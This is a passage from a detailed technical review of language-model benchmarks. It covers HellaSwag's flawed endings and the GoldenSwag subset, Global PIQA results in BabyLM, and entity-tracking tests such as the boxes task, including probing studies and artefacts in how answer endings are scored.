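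On average, the models made the same choice 68 per cent of the time when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question plays no decisive part in those cases, but the figure overstates the problem. The endings often point to the right answer, so even a person who read every question carefully would often make the same choice as a model that saw only the endings. The difference between the two accuracy columns is a better guide. Including the question raises accuracy by 7 to 18 points for the small models and 22 for the two large ones, so HellaSwag does measure something besides the quality of its endings.

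### Errors in the endings and a corrected version

Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check every question. It marked at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5 per cent of questions, but the right ending in only 1.5 per cent. It found grammatical mistakes in the wrong endings of 39.4 per cent of questions and in the right ending of 6.1 per cent. A model that assigns higher probability to well-formed English therefore has a large advantage. In 21.1 per cent of questions, another ending was as good as the official one. Only 4.9 per cent of questions met the researchers' standard for high quality. An earlier audit, by Edwin Chen in 2023, found errors in 36 per cent of 300 sampled questions.

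The length of the endings matters too. Llama 3.2 chose the right ending 72 per cent of the time when it was the longest, and 59 per cent of the time when a wrong ending was the longest.

In 2026, Chizhov and colleagues revised the study under the title *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* and compared labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those of two people on 100 questions. The two people chose the same best ending 86 per cent of the time, but agreed only 40 per cent of the time on whether a question contained a nonsensical wrong ending. The 84.5 per cent figure is therefore uncertain. The answer-only scores are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as nonsense.

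The revision also reports that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did better on PIQA and Global PIQA items whose wrong answers contained grammatical mistakes. WinoGrande's answer options had no such mistakes.

Chizhov and colleagues also released a corrected subset of HellaSwag called GoldenSwag. They removed questions that had language errors, doubtful answers or endings that differed too much in length, as well as every question that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without seeing it. This left 1,525 questions, 15.2 per cent of the original set. The large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. The small models scored lower, and their answer-only scores fell below chance.

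The researchers had removed the questions that these same models answered correctly using only the endings, so low scores were almost guaranteed. The below-chance scores therefore don't show that the remaining endings contain no cues. Testing models that weren't used in the filtering would be more informative.

### Why the scores still separate small models

Large models have little room left to improve on HellaSwag. OLMo 2 scores 87, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reaches 92 when given all four endings and asked to choose one. The remaining gap to the human score of 95.6 means little because so many of the questions are doubtful.

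The eight smaller models in the table score from 41 to 69. With about 10,000 questions, a difference of about 1.4 points between two models is usually too large to be luck. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC also work without prompting, so Velasco and Roque could use them for models with as few as 28 million parameters.

A wide spread in HellaSwag scores can come mainly from differences other than common sense. SmolLM2 leads Pleias by 28 points with the question and by 18 points with the answers alone, so nearly two thirds of its lead comes from being better at recognising a well-written or sensible ending. That ability is useful and probably improves with better training text, but grammar tests measure part of it more directly. Developers who report HellaSwag scores could add the answer-only score, which needs only a second run over shorter text.

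PIQA is also still used, for instance in the developers' reports on Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Its 2019 scores are a poor comparison for small models today, because the 2019 models trained on PIQA's 16,000 example questions before the test.

### Global PIQA in BabyLM

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote *Global PIQA*, which covers 141 language varieties. Its two parts differ in the number of answer options and in other ways.

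For the two-option part, native speakers wrote at least 100 items in their own language, often about local food or customs. Their guidelines were to make the two answers as similar as possible and to test knowledge that an average speaker would have. Where there were enough items, the organisers dropped those whose answers differed too much in length. They then chose 100 items per language. A language model was involved in writing 4.1 per cent of the chosen items.

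Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions for the four-option part, about things such as the uses of objects, the order of events and simple counting. Other contributors corrected machine translations of the questions. The organisers dropped six that were ambiguous in English or became so in translation, leaving 103 in the English version. One of the six depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both.

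For models that have only been pretrained, the scoring rule divides each answer's log-probability by its length in bytes. *Global PIQA* warns that this format can be difficult for such models without worked examples in the prompt. The four-option items are all questions with answers, a form that may be rare in the children's stories and film subtitles a small model is trained on.

BabyLM's organisers announced this hidden task so late that teams could hardly choose training text with it in mind, as Wasserman and Beauchemin had done for EWoK. The ten leading Strict-Small entries in Yang and colleagues' comparison all scored close enough to the chance level of 37.5 that their results could be explained by guessing. Meyer's four models trained on 10 million words scored 30.7 to 35.3, and his four trained on 100 million words scored 35.3 to 40.2.

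All four of Meyer's smaller-budget models scored below chance. The lowest score is just outside the range that guessing usually produces, and one such score among eight models is unremarkable. But the four models answered the same items, so a shared preference for certain wrong answers could also have lowered all their scores. Testing the models on the answer options without the questions would help distinguish guessing from a shared preference, because a preference that comes from the answers' wording should remain.

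Models that learn mainly from text can answer the *Global PIQA* items. The strongest open model tested, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, averaged 84.9 per cent on the two-option part and 82.4 per cent on the four-option part across all languages. Some closed systems from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which newer models have since replaced, passed 90 per cent on both. Among the open models, accuracy rose steadily with size up to about 30 to 40 billion parameters. These models were instruction-trained and wrote out their answers, so their scores are only roughly comparable with BabyLM's.

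### Whether ten million words could contain the knowledge

Dividing Gordon and Van Durme's counts by 100,000 gives the number of times each phrase would occur in 10 million words of similar text, which is a rough estimate of how much everyday knowledge a small corpus contains.

| Phrase | In about a trillion words | Expected in 10 million | Expected in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 28 | 284 |
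| breathed | 725,034 | 7 | 73 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 4 | 39 |
| was late | 368,922 | 4 | 37 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 2 | 17 |
| my, your, his or her spleen | 47,216 | 0.5 | 5 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 0.2 | 2 |

The BabyLM corpus differs from web text, and Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary by genre. Speech to children probably mentions murder less often and eyes and noses more often. Still, going by the table, a model with 10 million words of training text might see "exhaled" only twice, and a commonsense item usually requires more than one fact that text rarely states. To choose between the hair net and the solid seal, a model has to connect vacuum cleaners with suction, and hair nets with holes that let air through but stop small objects. LongTail-Swap showed that small models handle the meanings of rare words badly even when an item depends on only one word.

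Children's stories, by contrast, may mention common objects such as cups, doors and puddles hundreds of times. Their sentences imply a good deal about these objects, as the one about the dropped glass does. A model trained on ten million words could therefore learn some of the knowledge that Global PIQA tests. A filter like the one in *Baby Scale* could limit the test to items whose objects occur often in the corpus, but the test has only 203 items, so too few would remain for a firm result.

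A young child would also be a misleading standard here. Bisk and colleagues note that children begin to form categories from the physical properties of objects before they learn language. A child who knows that a sieve won't hold water may have learned it in the bath, so a text-only model that fails the same item hasn't necessarily learned less efficiently from words than the child did.

Scores at chance still put a limit on what the models know. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the items and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then

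$$37.5+62.5\,k$$

The best of the leading entries scored 40.7, which would correspond to knowledge of about 5 per cent of the items. Allowing for luck, its true expected score could be as high as 47, which corresponds to about 15 per cent. The result therefore rules out broad physical commonsense but not a small amount of it, and it can't show which of the ten entries has more.

The scores still affect the ranking, because BabyLM's overall score is the average of nine results, including Global PIQA. In Yang and colleagues' September comparison, their two models ranked first and second, 0.23 points apart. Four or five more correct answers on Global PIQA would have closed that gap.

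## What entity tracking is and how the boxes task tests it

Entity tracking is the ability to keep up with the states of things as a text changes them. If Ana puts a letter in an empty drawer and Ben then takes out everything in it, a reader knows that the drawer is empty again, although no sentence says so. In an entity tracking test, the text states all the facts that an answer depends on, whereas a commonsense test leaves most of them out.

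Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, distinguish entity tracking from two other skills needed to follow a recipe. The reader has to notice when the recipe introduces something new, such as a bowl, and recognise that "a light batter" and "the final batter" are the same batter. Entity tracking is knowing, for example, that the eggs are now in the bowl.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, give a formal version. Each event computes a new state of one entity from the states before it:

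$$x_i \leftarrow f_i(x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If $x_0$ is the content of a box and the next sentence puts a coin into it, then $x_1$ is $x_0$ plus the coin.

### Binding, copying and recency

Binding is a simpler ability than entity tracking: connecting things that a text mentions together. A model that reads "The cup is in Box 1 and the rope is in Box 2" and completes "Box 2 contains the" with "rope" has bound each object to its box, but it has not tracked anything because nothing changed. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) proposes that a model gives each pair an internal label and answers by finding the pair whose label matches the query. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, found that labels based on position work well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but are less precise in the middle,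 where models need other mechanisms as well.

Programming similarly distinguishes variables that can be set only once from those that can be overwritten. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests both kinds in its StateBench benchmark. Two models with 7 billion parameters did well on the write-once variables and reached about 90 per cent on the overwritable ones. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with 275 million parameters fell to chance even on write-once variables when the texts were longer than those in its pretraining. These results are for whichever of six text formats suited each model best. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in one format but near chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet entries.

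A model can also appear to track an entity by repeating its initial description regardless of what happens afterwards, or by naming whatever the text last mentioned in connection with it.

### Seven boxes and twelve operations

The boxes task begins by describing seven numbered boxes, each holding at most three everyday objects. Up to twelve operations then put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 3 contains", and the model must supply exactly the right objects, in any order. BabyLM's version offers five endings instead. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios at random, allowing only operations possible at that point. They queried every box at the start and after each operation, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 items per scenario.

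The boxes task uses texts written for the test because a model may know from real recipes that eggs tend to end up in bowls, whereas a box can contain almost anything. The task also has no operation that empties a whole box, since the word "empty" would give the answer away.

Here is a shortened example with four boxes. "Box 1 contains the cup and the lamp. Box 2 contains the rope. Box 3 contains the drum. Box 4 contains the key. Move the lamp from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the rope from Box 2. Move the drum from Box 3 to Box 1. Put the coin into Box 3." The table compares the correct answers with those of a copier and a recency guesser.

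| Query | Operations on this box | Correct answer | Copier | Recency guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | cup, drum | cup, lamp | drum |
| Box 2 | 2 | lamp | rope | rope |
| Box 3 | 2 | coin | drum | coin |
| Box 4 | 0 | key | key | key |

The recency guesser gets half the boxes right without tracking anything, and the copier gets the one box that nobody touched.

The design allows another shortcut. Every operation names the objects it affects, and each object exists only once, so the last sentence that names an object always shows where it is. In the example, the last sentence naming the lamp puts it in Box 2, and the last one naming the rope removes it altogether. A system could score 100 per cent by looking up the last mention of each object, without working out what any box held along the way.

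Kim and Schuster also made a harder version, in which some operations move "the contents" of a box without naming them, so a system has to track what the box holds at that moment. In another version, an operation may mention "the guitar" when the scenario has a red one and a blue one, so the system has to identify which one was in that box.

### Why the number of operations matters

Each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so many queries concern a box that still has its original contents. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, show how much these queries can hide poor tracking. They tested Llama 7B and FLoat, a version further trained on arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

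| Items | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No operation on the queried box | 97.9 | 89.3 |
| One or more operations | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| All items | 28.7 | 27.6 |

These figures imply that about 26 per cent of the items involved an untouched box. Llama scored higher overall, but almost entirely by repeating the initial description. On the items that require tracking, FLoat scored slightly higher, but neither model beat a random baseline that chooses up to three objects from those mentioned with the queried box.

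Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting the queried box. Items with many such operations are also harder and rarer, so a single average would mostly reflect the easier ones.

The same reasoning weakens an earlier result. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave two models, T5 and BART, descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the numbers inside a model. The probe recovered a beaker's exact final contents about 75 per cent of the time. They took this as evidence that language models represent the changing states of things, although they reported that always predicting that a beaker's contents had not changed would score 62.7 per cent.

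Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that in another 24.9 per cent of cases, a full beaker ended up empty. Here the answer can be inferred from a single instruction, such as "Drain the fourth beaker". Together, the unchanged and emptied beakers made up 87.6 per cent of cases. The probe was right on 86.8 per cent of these but only 3.1 per cent of the rest, which required tracking. Those cases therefore contributed only about 0.4 percentage points to the overall accuracy of about 76 per cent.

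The models may still have been able to track entities, because the beaker task also requires adding quantities and knowing what colour a mixture has, and a model could fail on either. Li and colleagues had further evidence of tracking. They replaced the internal representation of one beaker with its representation from a text in which it had been drained, and the models then usually continued as if that beaker were empty. But every replacement came from a text with a draining instruction, so the experiment may show only that the word "drain" affects the beaker's representation.

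### Early results and training on code

Kim and Schuster gave most models an instruction and two worked examples, so their main experiment was not zero-shot in the sense used here. The table summarises the results for boxes whose contents had changed.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on much code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 250 million | no | near zero; mostly repeated the initial contents |
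| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | no | near zero; mostly repeated the initial contents |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | mostly repeated the initial contents |
| GPT-3.5 | not disclosed | yes | above the random baseline; over 25 per cent correct after seven operations |

GPT-3.5 also did better than the baseline when the worked examples were worded quite differently from the test, and when it had no worked examples. On the versions with unnamed contents or ambiguous objects, its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. GPT-4 did considerably better but declined in the same way.

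GPT-3.5 probably succeeded where GPT-3 failed because of its training on code, rather than on human feedback. All three GPT-3.5 models tested had trained on code, and they did better than the three GPT-3 models, including the one GPT-3.5 model that had no training on human feedback. Programs constantly change the values of their variables, so learning to predict the next line of code may train a model to track those changes.

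Smaller models could learn the task from examples. After fine-tuning, the 2019-generation T5 was almost perfect on new scenarios in the same format. A T5 that had not been pretrained nearly always answered that the box was empty, so the model needed pretraining to learn the task. But the pretrained T5 did no better than the random baseline when it was fine-tuned on sequences of at most two operations and then tested on longer sequences with new wording.

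In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether training on code improves entity tracking by comparing open base models with versions trained further on code. The extra training clearly helped Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B, but it helped Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B only a little. DeepSeek's extra training covered 2 trillion tokens of code and Llama's only 500 billion, so both the size of the model and the amount of code seem to matter. Further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, but the comparison is uneven because some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B, scored 64.9 per cent on boxes affected by at least one operation.

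These results are now mostly of historical interest for large models, because Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models handled overwritable variables well on StateBench, which makes a similar distinction. They are also weak evidence about the minimum model size needed for tracking, since Drożdż and Heilbron found that much smaller models succeeded on short stories.

### How models arrive at the answer

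A correct answer doesn't show whether a model updated the contents of the boxes as it read. To investigate this, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside three models, mainly CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the models no worked examples. They also reworded the descriptions ("The cup is in Box 1") so that a model could not simply copy what had followed "Box 1 contains" earlier in the text.

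They placed probes at the last word before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Local probes tested whether each object was in the queried box, and global probes tested which box, if any, each object was in. Both kinds should succeed if a model updates the whole scene as it reads. On objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama's local probes scored nearly 0.9, where guessing would score about 0.5, and its global probes scored below 0.3, where guessing would score about 0.12.

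The 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most mentioned objects are not in the queried box, and a probe that always answered "absent" would also score well above 0.5. It is more informative that the local probes found 63 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and that 57 per cent of the objects they reported were there. Similar probes placed on the operations earlier in the text found 29 per cent, and only 13 per cent of their reports were right. The model evidently combines the information about a box once it reaches the query.

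Tang and colleagues also checked whether the models then work through the operations in order. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, so a model that did this should represent the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. The probes detected no such sequence. The models seem to gather the relevant phrases all at once. These results make a hidden record of the whole scene unlikely but do not rule it out, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

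The model adds an object much as it binds one, by connecting the new object to its box and retrieving it by its position in the text. To remove an object, the model attaches what the researchers call a remove tag to it, which makes that object less likely to appear in the answer. When the researchers erased the tag at the object, the models often named the removed object again, while erasing the matching signal at the box number changed nothing. Because the tag that affects the answer is attached to the object rather than to the pair of object and box, removing an object from one box also suppresses it in every other box.

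This does no harm in the original task, where each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three situations missing from the original task, and wrote 300 items for each. The table illustrates the situations with invented examples and shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Query | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
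| The scarf is in Box 2. "Remove the scarf from Box 1." | Box 2 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 1 and 2 each hold a scarf. "Remove the scarf from Box 1." | Box 2 | 56% | 27% |
| "Remove the scarf from Box 1. Put the scarf into Box 2." | Box 2 | 62% | 1% |

The items with two scarves are the best evidence. The first situation is doubtful as a test, because a person might also take the scarf out of Box 2, assuming that the writer had confused the box numbers. The researchers did not try the items on people. In the third situation the larger model almost never made the predicted error, so its answers must depend partly on the order of events. Erasing the tag corrected about three quarters of both models' errors on the items with two scarves, which supports the explanation, but it corrected only a quarter of CodeLlama's errors in the third situation.

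Most of the other models the researchers tested also used this suppression mechanism for objects removed from unrelated boxes, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which did not have the extra training on code. CodeLlama tracks entities poorly. Even when the researchers left out empty boxes, it named the exact contents only 28.5 per cent of the time after two operations, so much of the analysis relies on items where at least the first word of its answer was right. Llama 3.1 scored 56.3 per cent after two operations without worked examples and 73.7 per cent with two examples. The researchers found signs that examples can change the mechanism in some models.

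### Whether gathering counts as tracking

On a behavioural definition, a system tracks entities if it gives the correct final state on items where copying, recency and single words lead to wrong answers. A mechanistic definition requires more. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe state tracking as repeatedly updating an internal summary of the situation, so that each new state depends on the previous one and the latest input:

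$$s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

Entity tracking is different from looking up earlier words, which transformers do very well. Llama 3.1 tracks entities with moderate success by the behavioural definition, but the probes found no evidence that it does so by the mechanistic one.

A good argument for the behavioural definition is that people don't need to update every box either. Someone who can reread the text and is asked about Box 1 will probably look for the sentences that mention it, and we would still say they can keep track of boxes. Kim and Schuster consider a person who can reread the text the fair comparison, because a transformer has the whole text available when it answers. Updating all seven boxes after every sentence would be wasted effort if the question concerns only one.

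The mechanistic definition matters because gathering information by name is not always enough to locate an object. On ordinary put, remove and move operations, with only one of each object, the last mention of each object decides the answer, so the two definitions lead to the same conclusion. They can lead to different conclusions when two objects share a name, when a removal names the wrong box, or when an object returns after its removal. They also differ when an operation moves "the contents" of a box. For example, if a cup starts in Box 1, the contents of Box 1 move to Box 2, and the contents of Box 2 then move to Box 3, the cup ends up in Box 3, but no sentence mentions the two together.

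A transformer does not have to follow even such a chain one change at a time. Fagnou and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, it needs at least $\log_2(n+1)$ layers to follow $n$ linked changes, because each layer can double the length of the chain it connects. Four layers would be enough in principle for 15 changes. In their experiment with chains of 15 changes, models with one, two and three layers scored 49.9, 77.6 and 90.9 per cent, and models needed four or five layers to reach 100 per cent.

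Models that learned from ordinary text do much worse than this limit allows. StateBench includes problems in which two variables swap values, so each variable's new value depends on the other's current value. The open models, with 275 million to 7 billion parameters, performed at chance on these problems at every text length. The frontier models handled short texts but fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

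The behavioural definition is more useful for interpreting a test score, because answers alone can't show whether a model updated anything. But a claim that a model tracks entities should then cover only the kinds of items in the test. A high score on the original boxes items shows that a model can find and combine sentences that name each object, but gives little reason to expect success with unnamed contents or duplicate objects.

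## Entity tracking scores in small models

Models trained on 10 or 100 million words score from 13 to 43 per cent on BabyLM's version of the boxes task, where chance is 20 per cent. The higher scores often come from models trained on less text. Drożdż and Heilbron, using short stories instead of boxes, report human-level entity tracking in a model with only 410 million parameters. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different tests and from models trained on very different amounts of text.

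### From written answers to five endings

In the original task, a model has to write out a box's contents, and only exactly the right objects count, so a general preference for short or common answers helps little. That preference can help a great deal in BabyLM's version, where the model chooses among five endings. Charpentier and colleagues introduced this version in 2025. They based some wrong endings on likely mistakes: what the box held earlier, what a neighbouring box holds, or the result of the latest operation. They generated others by randomly swapping, adding or removing objects.

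Suppose Box 1 starts with a cup and a lamp. The lamp moves to Box 2, which was empty, a drum moves into Box 1, and finally a coin goes into Box 3. The table shows five possible endings for "Box 1 contains". The last column gives their log-probabilities under a model that assigns the same probability to each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, assuming each word is one token.

| Ending | Origin | Tokens | Log-probability |
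|---|---|---|---|
| the cup and the drum | right answer | 5 | −54.1 |
| the cup and the lamp | earlier contents | 5 | −54.1 |
| the lamp | neighbouring box | 2 | −21.6 |
| the coin | latest operation | 2 | −21.6 |
| the cup | right answer with one object removed | 2 | −21.6 |

This model can't get the item right, because every extra token lowers the total by 10.8. If the question were about Box 2, where the right ending is "the lamp", the same preference for short endings would help it. Word frequency also matters once training begins, since a model soon learns that "cup" is more common than "drum". A model with a fixed preference therefore scores the percentage of items where that preference happens to pick the right ending, which may not be near 20%.

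### Untrained models that score 42 per cent

Bylinina's masked models scored about 42 per cent on entity tracking before training, and their scores collapsed as training went on. Starting from images only delayed the collapse by about 1,000 steps, so at about that point in training the models that started from images were 17 points ahead of their text-only counterpart. All three vision models produced this lead, but it depended on the tokenizer. It reached 17 points with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but peaked at 1.0 with 75,000 and 1.7 with 100,000.

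Bylinina's models also scored lowest on items with no operations on the queried box, which should be the easiest, and highest on items with five operations. This was true at every stage of training. She concludes that entity-tracking scores from masked models are an artefact of the scoring and leaves them out of her analysis.

Her figure of 42 per cent fits the calculation above. An untrained network gives all tokens similar probabilities, so it should nearly always pick one of the shortest endings. If so, the right ending must be the shortest, or tied for shortest, in far more than one in five items. Counting tokens in the test data would confirm this without running a model.

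Her conclusion covers all masked models, but her evidence comes from one design trained on about 10 million words. A masked model trained on more text might actually track what is in the boxes. Evidence of that would require the model to score higher than its untrained version and to do best on the items with the fewest operations. The second requirement is harder to meet by accident.

### Whether causal models have the same problem

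The calculation does not depend on masking tokens. An untrained causal model also gives all tokens similar probabilities, so it should start out favouring short endings. Bylinina tested only masked models, but several puzzling results from causal models fit this explanation.

Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, trained BLaLM, a causal model with 270 million parameters. BLaLM replaces the transformer's attention, which relates each word to earlier ones, with a component that processes the text in order and updates a running memory. They tried several learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the parameters. The table gives the scores in per cent.

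| Learning rate | BLiMP, 10 million words | Entity tracking, 10 million | BLiMP, 100 million words | Entity tracking, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 73.8 | 17.4 |
| 0.0003 | 67.2 | 33.4 | 75.9 | 15.1 |
| 0.0004 | 69.6 | 41.9 | 66.8 | 33.5 |
| 0.0005 | 69.1 | 26.8 | 76.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.0006 | 70.0 | 18.9 | 76.4 | 18.6 |
| 0.0007 | 70.7 | 38.9 | 75.9 | 19.5 |

At learning rates of 0.0004 and above, the 10-million-word models differ by less than two points on BLiMP but by 23 on entity tracking. Among the 100-million-word models, the one with the lowest grammar score has the highest entity-tracking score. The learning rate may not be the cause of these differences. When Haller and colleagues trained a 100-million-word model three times with identical settings, it scored 13.25, 32.80 and 14.72 on entity tracking, while its BLiMP scores stayed between 74.4 and 76.5.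 They tested on only a fifth of the items and reported the checkpoint with the best average over all tests. Both choices increase the effect of chance, but it is hard to explain a 19-point gap between identical runs by these choices alone.

More text also lowered the scores. In a comparison of two corpora at a fixed learning rate, the four models trained on 10 million words scored between 35.2 and 42.0, close to Bylinina's untrained models. The four trained on 100 million words scored between 14.7 and 34.8, though their grammar was better. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* shows the same tendency in causal models with 58 to 705 million parameters. It compares text from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with BabyLM text, at 10 and 37 million words. All eight kinds of model trained at both sizes improved on BLiMP with more text, but six got worse at entity tracking. An ability learned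 from text should not usually decline with more text.

These swings affect conclusions about model design. Haller and colleagues report that, when trained on 10 million words, their best BLaLM model averaged 35.96 across six tests and their best standard transformer averaged 32.27. On entity tracking alone, the scores were 40.93 and 18.07. Without that test, the averages are 35.0 and 35.1, so BLaLM's whole advantage comes from a score that may have little to do with tracking.

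### Scores below chance

The preference for short endings could explain high scores early in training, but many trained causal models score below 20, which random guessing would rarely produce on a test with enough items. These models may be copying the initial description, which would lead them to choose the wrong ending made from the box's earlier contents.

*Different Corpora, Different Skills* computes the BabyLM score by averaging the accuracies on groups of items. Suppose these groups are the six operation counts from zero to five, and the wrong endings for every changed box include its initial contents. A model that always copied the initial contents would then score 100 on one group and 0 on the other five, for an average of 16.7. The official GPT-2 baseline for 100 million words scores 16.9, and the study's four models trained on 37 million words of BabyLM text scored 16.4, 16.7,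 17.0 and 17.1 in the main run. This match may be a coincidence, since other preferences can give the same average. Separate scores for each operation count would show whether the models were copying, because a copying model should be nearly perfect on untouched boxes. Teams in 2025 had to submit separate scores for each group of items at every intermediate stage of training, so the organisers may already have the data. Bylinina's masked models did worst on untouched boxes, so those models were not copying.

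Copying could also explain the learning curves in Charpentier and colleagues' report. Entity-tracking scores in the Strict track, and less clearly in Strict-Small, started high, dropped and then rose again. The organisers compare this with a known pattern in which larger models first get worse at a task and then better. On this explanation, scores start high because short endings happen to be right, then drop when the model learns to copy and picks the wrong endings designed to detect copying. The later rise could be real tracking or another change in which endings the model rates as probable.

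The models in *Different Corpora, Different Skills* read at most 128 tokens, but the longest items run to about 200 to 250. For items over the limit, the evaluation cut off the beginning, which describes what each box contains, so the models lacked information they needed. Raising the limit to 256 tokens did not reliably improve scores, and one model's score fell from 25.4 to 13.5, probably because it had not been trained on texts that long.

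### Dialogue models, encyclopaedias and tokenizers

Padovani and colleagues were surprised that their dialogue model beat an official baseline on entity tracking, 30.7 to 28.1. The same model scored 56.1 on BLiMP, where the baseline scored 72.2. Further training with rewards for good replies produced entity-tracking scores from 16.2 to 36.0 but changed the BLiMP score by less than a point. The rewards were based on how a child might answer a caregiver, and for one of them the judging model was instructed to rate very short replies low. Such training could change the probability the model gives to short endings without improving its ability to track entities.

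The style of the training text also matters. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* trained each design from two random starting points, and models trained on the encyclopaedia scored higher on entity tracking than those trained on the BabyLM text in 18 of 20 comparisons. Velasco and Roque found that models trained on more complex text did better on entity tracking. The encyclopaedia study suggests that its models benefited because long descriptive passages with a stable topic resemble the test texts. That is plausible, but the encyclopaedia's documents are also much longer, averaging 1,089 words against 8.6 in the BabyLM text, so the models may learn to predict lists of different lengths. Whether a tendency towards longer lists helps depends on how often the correct ending is short.

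The effect of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of larger ones, also counts against the idea that entity tracking scores measure a simple skill. In the main 10-million-word runs, distillation raised the score by 11.0 points when the training text was the encyclopaedia and lowered it by 8.3 when it was BabyLM text. The distilled encyclopaedia model scored 37.1, although the two models it imitated scored 26.1 and 25.4. A student would not normally be that much better than both its teachers at an ability it supposedly learned partly from them.

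The tokenizer behind the large gain on EWoK also raised entity tracking scores by about 40 per cent, according to Charpentier and colleagues. A new tokenizer changes the number of tokens in each ending, so it can change which ending the model chooses even if the model doesn't follow the text any better. The leading 2026 entries score between 16.6 and 29.4. Without untrained baselines for these models, those scores don't show whether the models can track entities at all.

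The evidence that the scores don't measure entity tracking is weaker for causal models than for masked ones, because it comes from patterns in trained models, without a direct check of untrained ones. Still, real tracking explains few of these patterns. The form of the endings probably affects both kinds of model, although trained causal models often score below chance where untrained masked models score far above it.

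### Short stories and human readers

Drożdż and Heilbron avoided several of these problems by using stories about a person tidying a room. The stories range in difficulty from one object going into one container to four objects spread over four containers. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent. In one story, Nora puts a stamp into a bag and then moves it to a box. The right continuation has her taking the stamp out of the box, and the wrong one has her taking it out of the bag. Both continuations have the same number of words.

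Each model was tested on 50 stories for each of 11 combinations of difficulty and object, or 550 in all. Random guessing on 550 independent items gives a score between about 45.8 and 54.2 in 95 per cent of cases. The smallest Pythia model scored 53.5, so it may have been guessing. Scores rose steadily with size, to 89.6 at 12 billion parameters. Drożdż and Heilbron report the first human-level result at 410 million parameters.

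The human standard comes from 48 native English speakers, who saw only the first four levels of difficulty. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. On the two-option version, their accuracy averaged 79.3 per cent, falling from 89.0 at the easiest level to 76.0 at the fourth. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference to their accuracy.

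The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 per cent on a task, which left 43 people for the two-option version and raised the human average. But people answered from memory under time pressure, which put them at a disadvantage to a transformer that has the whole story available. They missed one in nine of the easiest items, in which a single object goes into a single container, and this suggests lapses of attention. "Human-level" here refers to hurried readers, and careful readers with the text in front of them would probably score higher.

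### A cue that solves the stories

A model might guess an object's container from common associations, such as letters with drawers. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words, such as "rint" for "ring", or with things that don't belong in a container, such as a volcano or happiness. The changes made the stories far less probable, by a factor of at least 10¹⁷ for the invented words. Accuracy nevertheless stayed within three points of the original for all model families, so the models were evidently not relying on these associations.

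These controls do not rule out cues that work for any noun. One simple cue is the last container named in the last sentence that mentions the object. Choosing that container gives the right answer in all 22 example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, 11 for each question format. All the stories come from the same templates, so this rule probably solves nearly the whole test. A cruder rule ignores the object and chooses whichever of the two containers appears later in the story. It solves 7 of the 11 examples in the two-option format (64 per cent). In three of those seven, the wrong container does not appear in the story, so a model could answer correctly just by tending to repeat words.

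The cruder cue could explain much of the gap between chance and the smaller models' scores, but using it alone would score well below 79 per cent. To do as well as people, a model has to connect the container with the right object and with the latest event involving that object. Copying the first description is not enough for this, but looking up the object's last mention is, as it is on the ordinary boxes items.

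The scoring also adds noise. Each continuation includes a second container, where the person puts the object next, and this container is unrelated to where the object was. In the printed examples, the second container in the right continuation is always the first container in the wrong one. The total therefore includes the probability of an arbitrary destination, which could turn a correct preference into a wrong choice. Scoring only the words through the first container would remove this noise.

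### Format, size and amount of text

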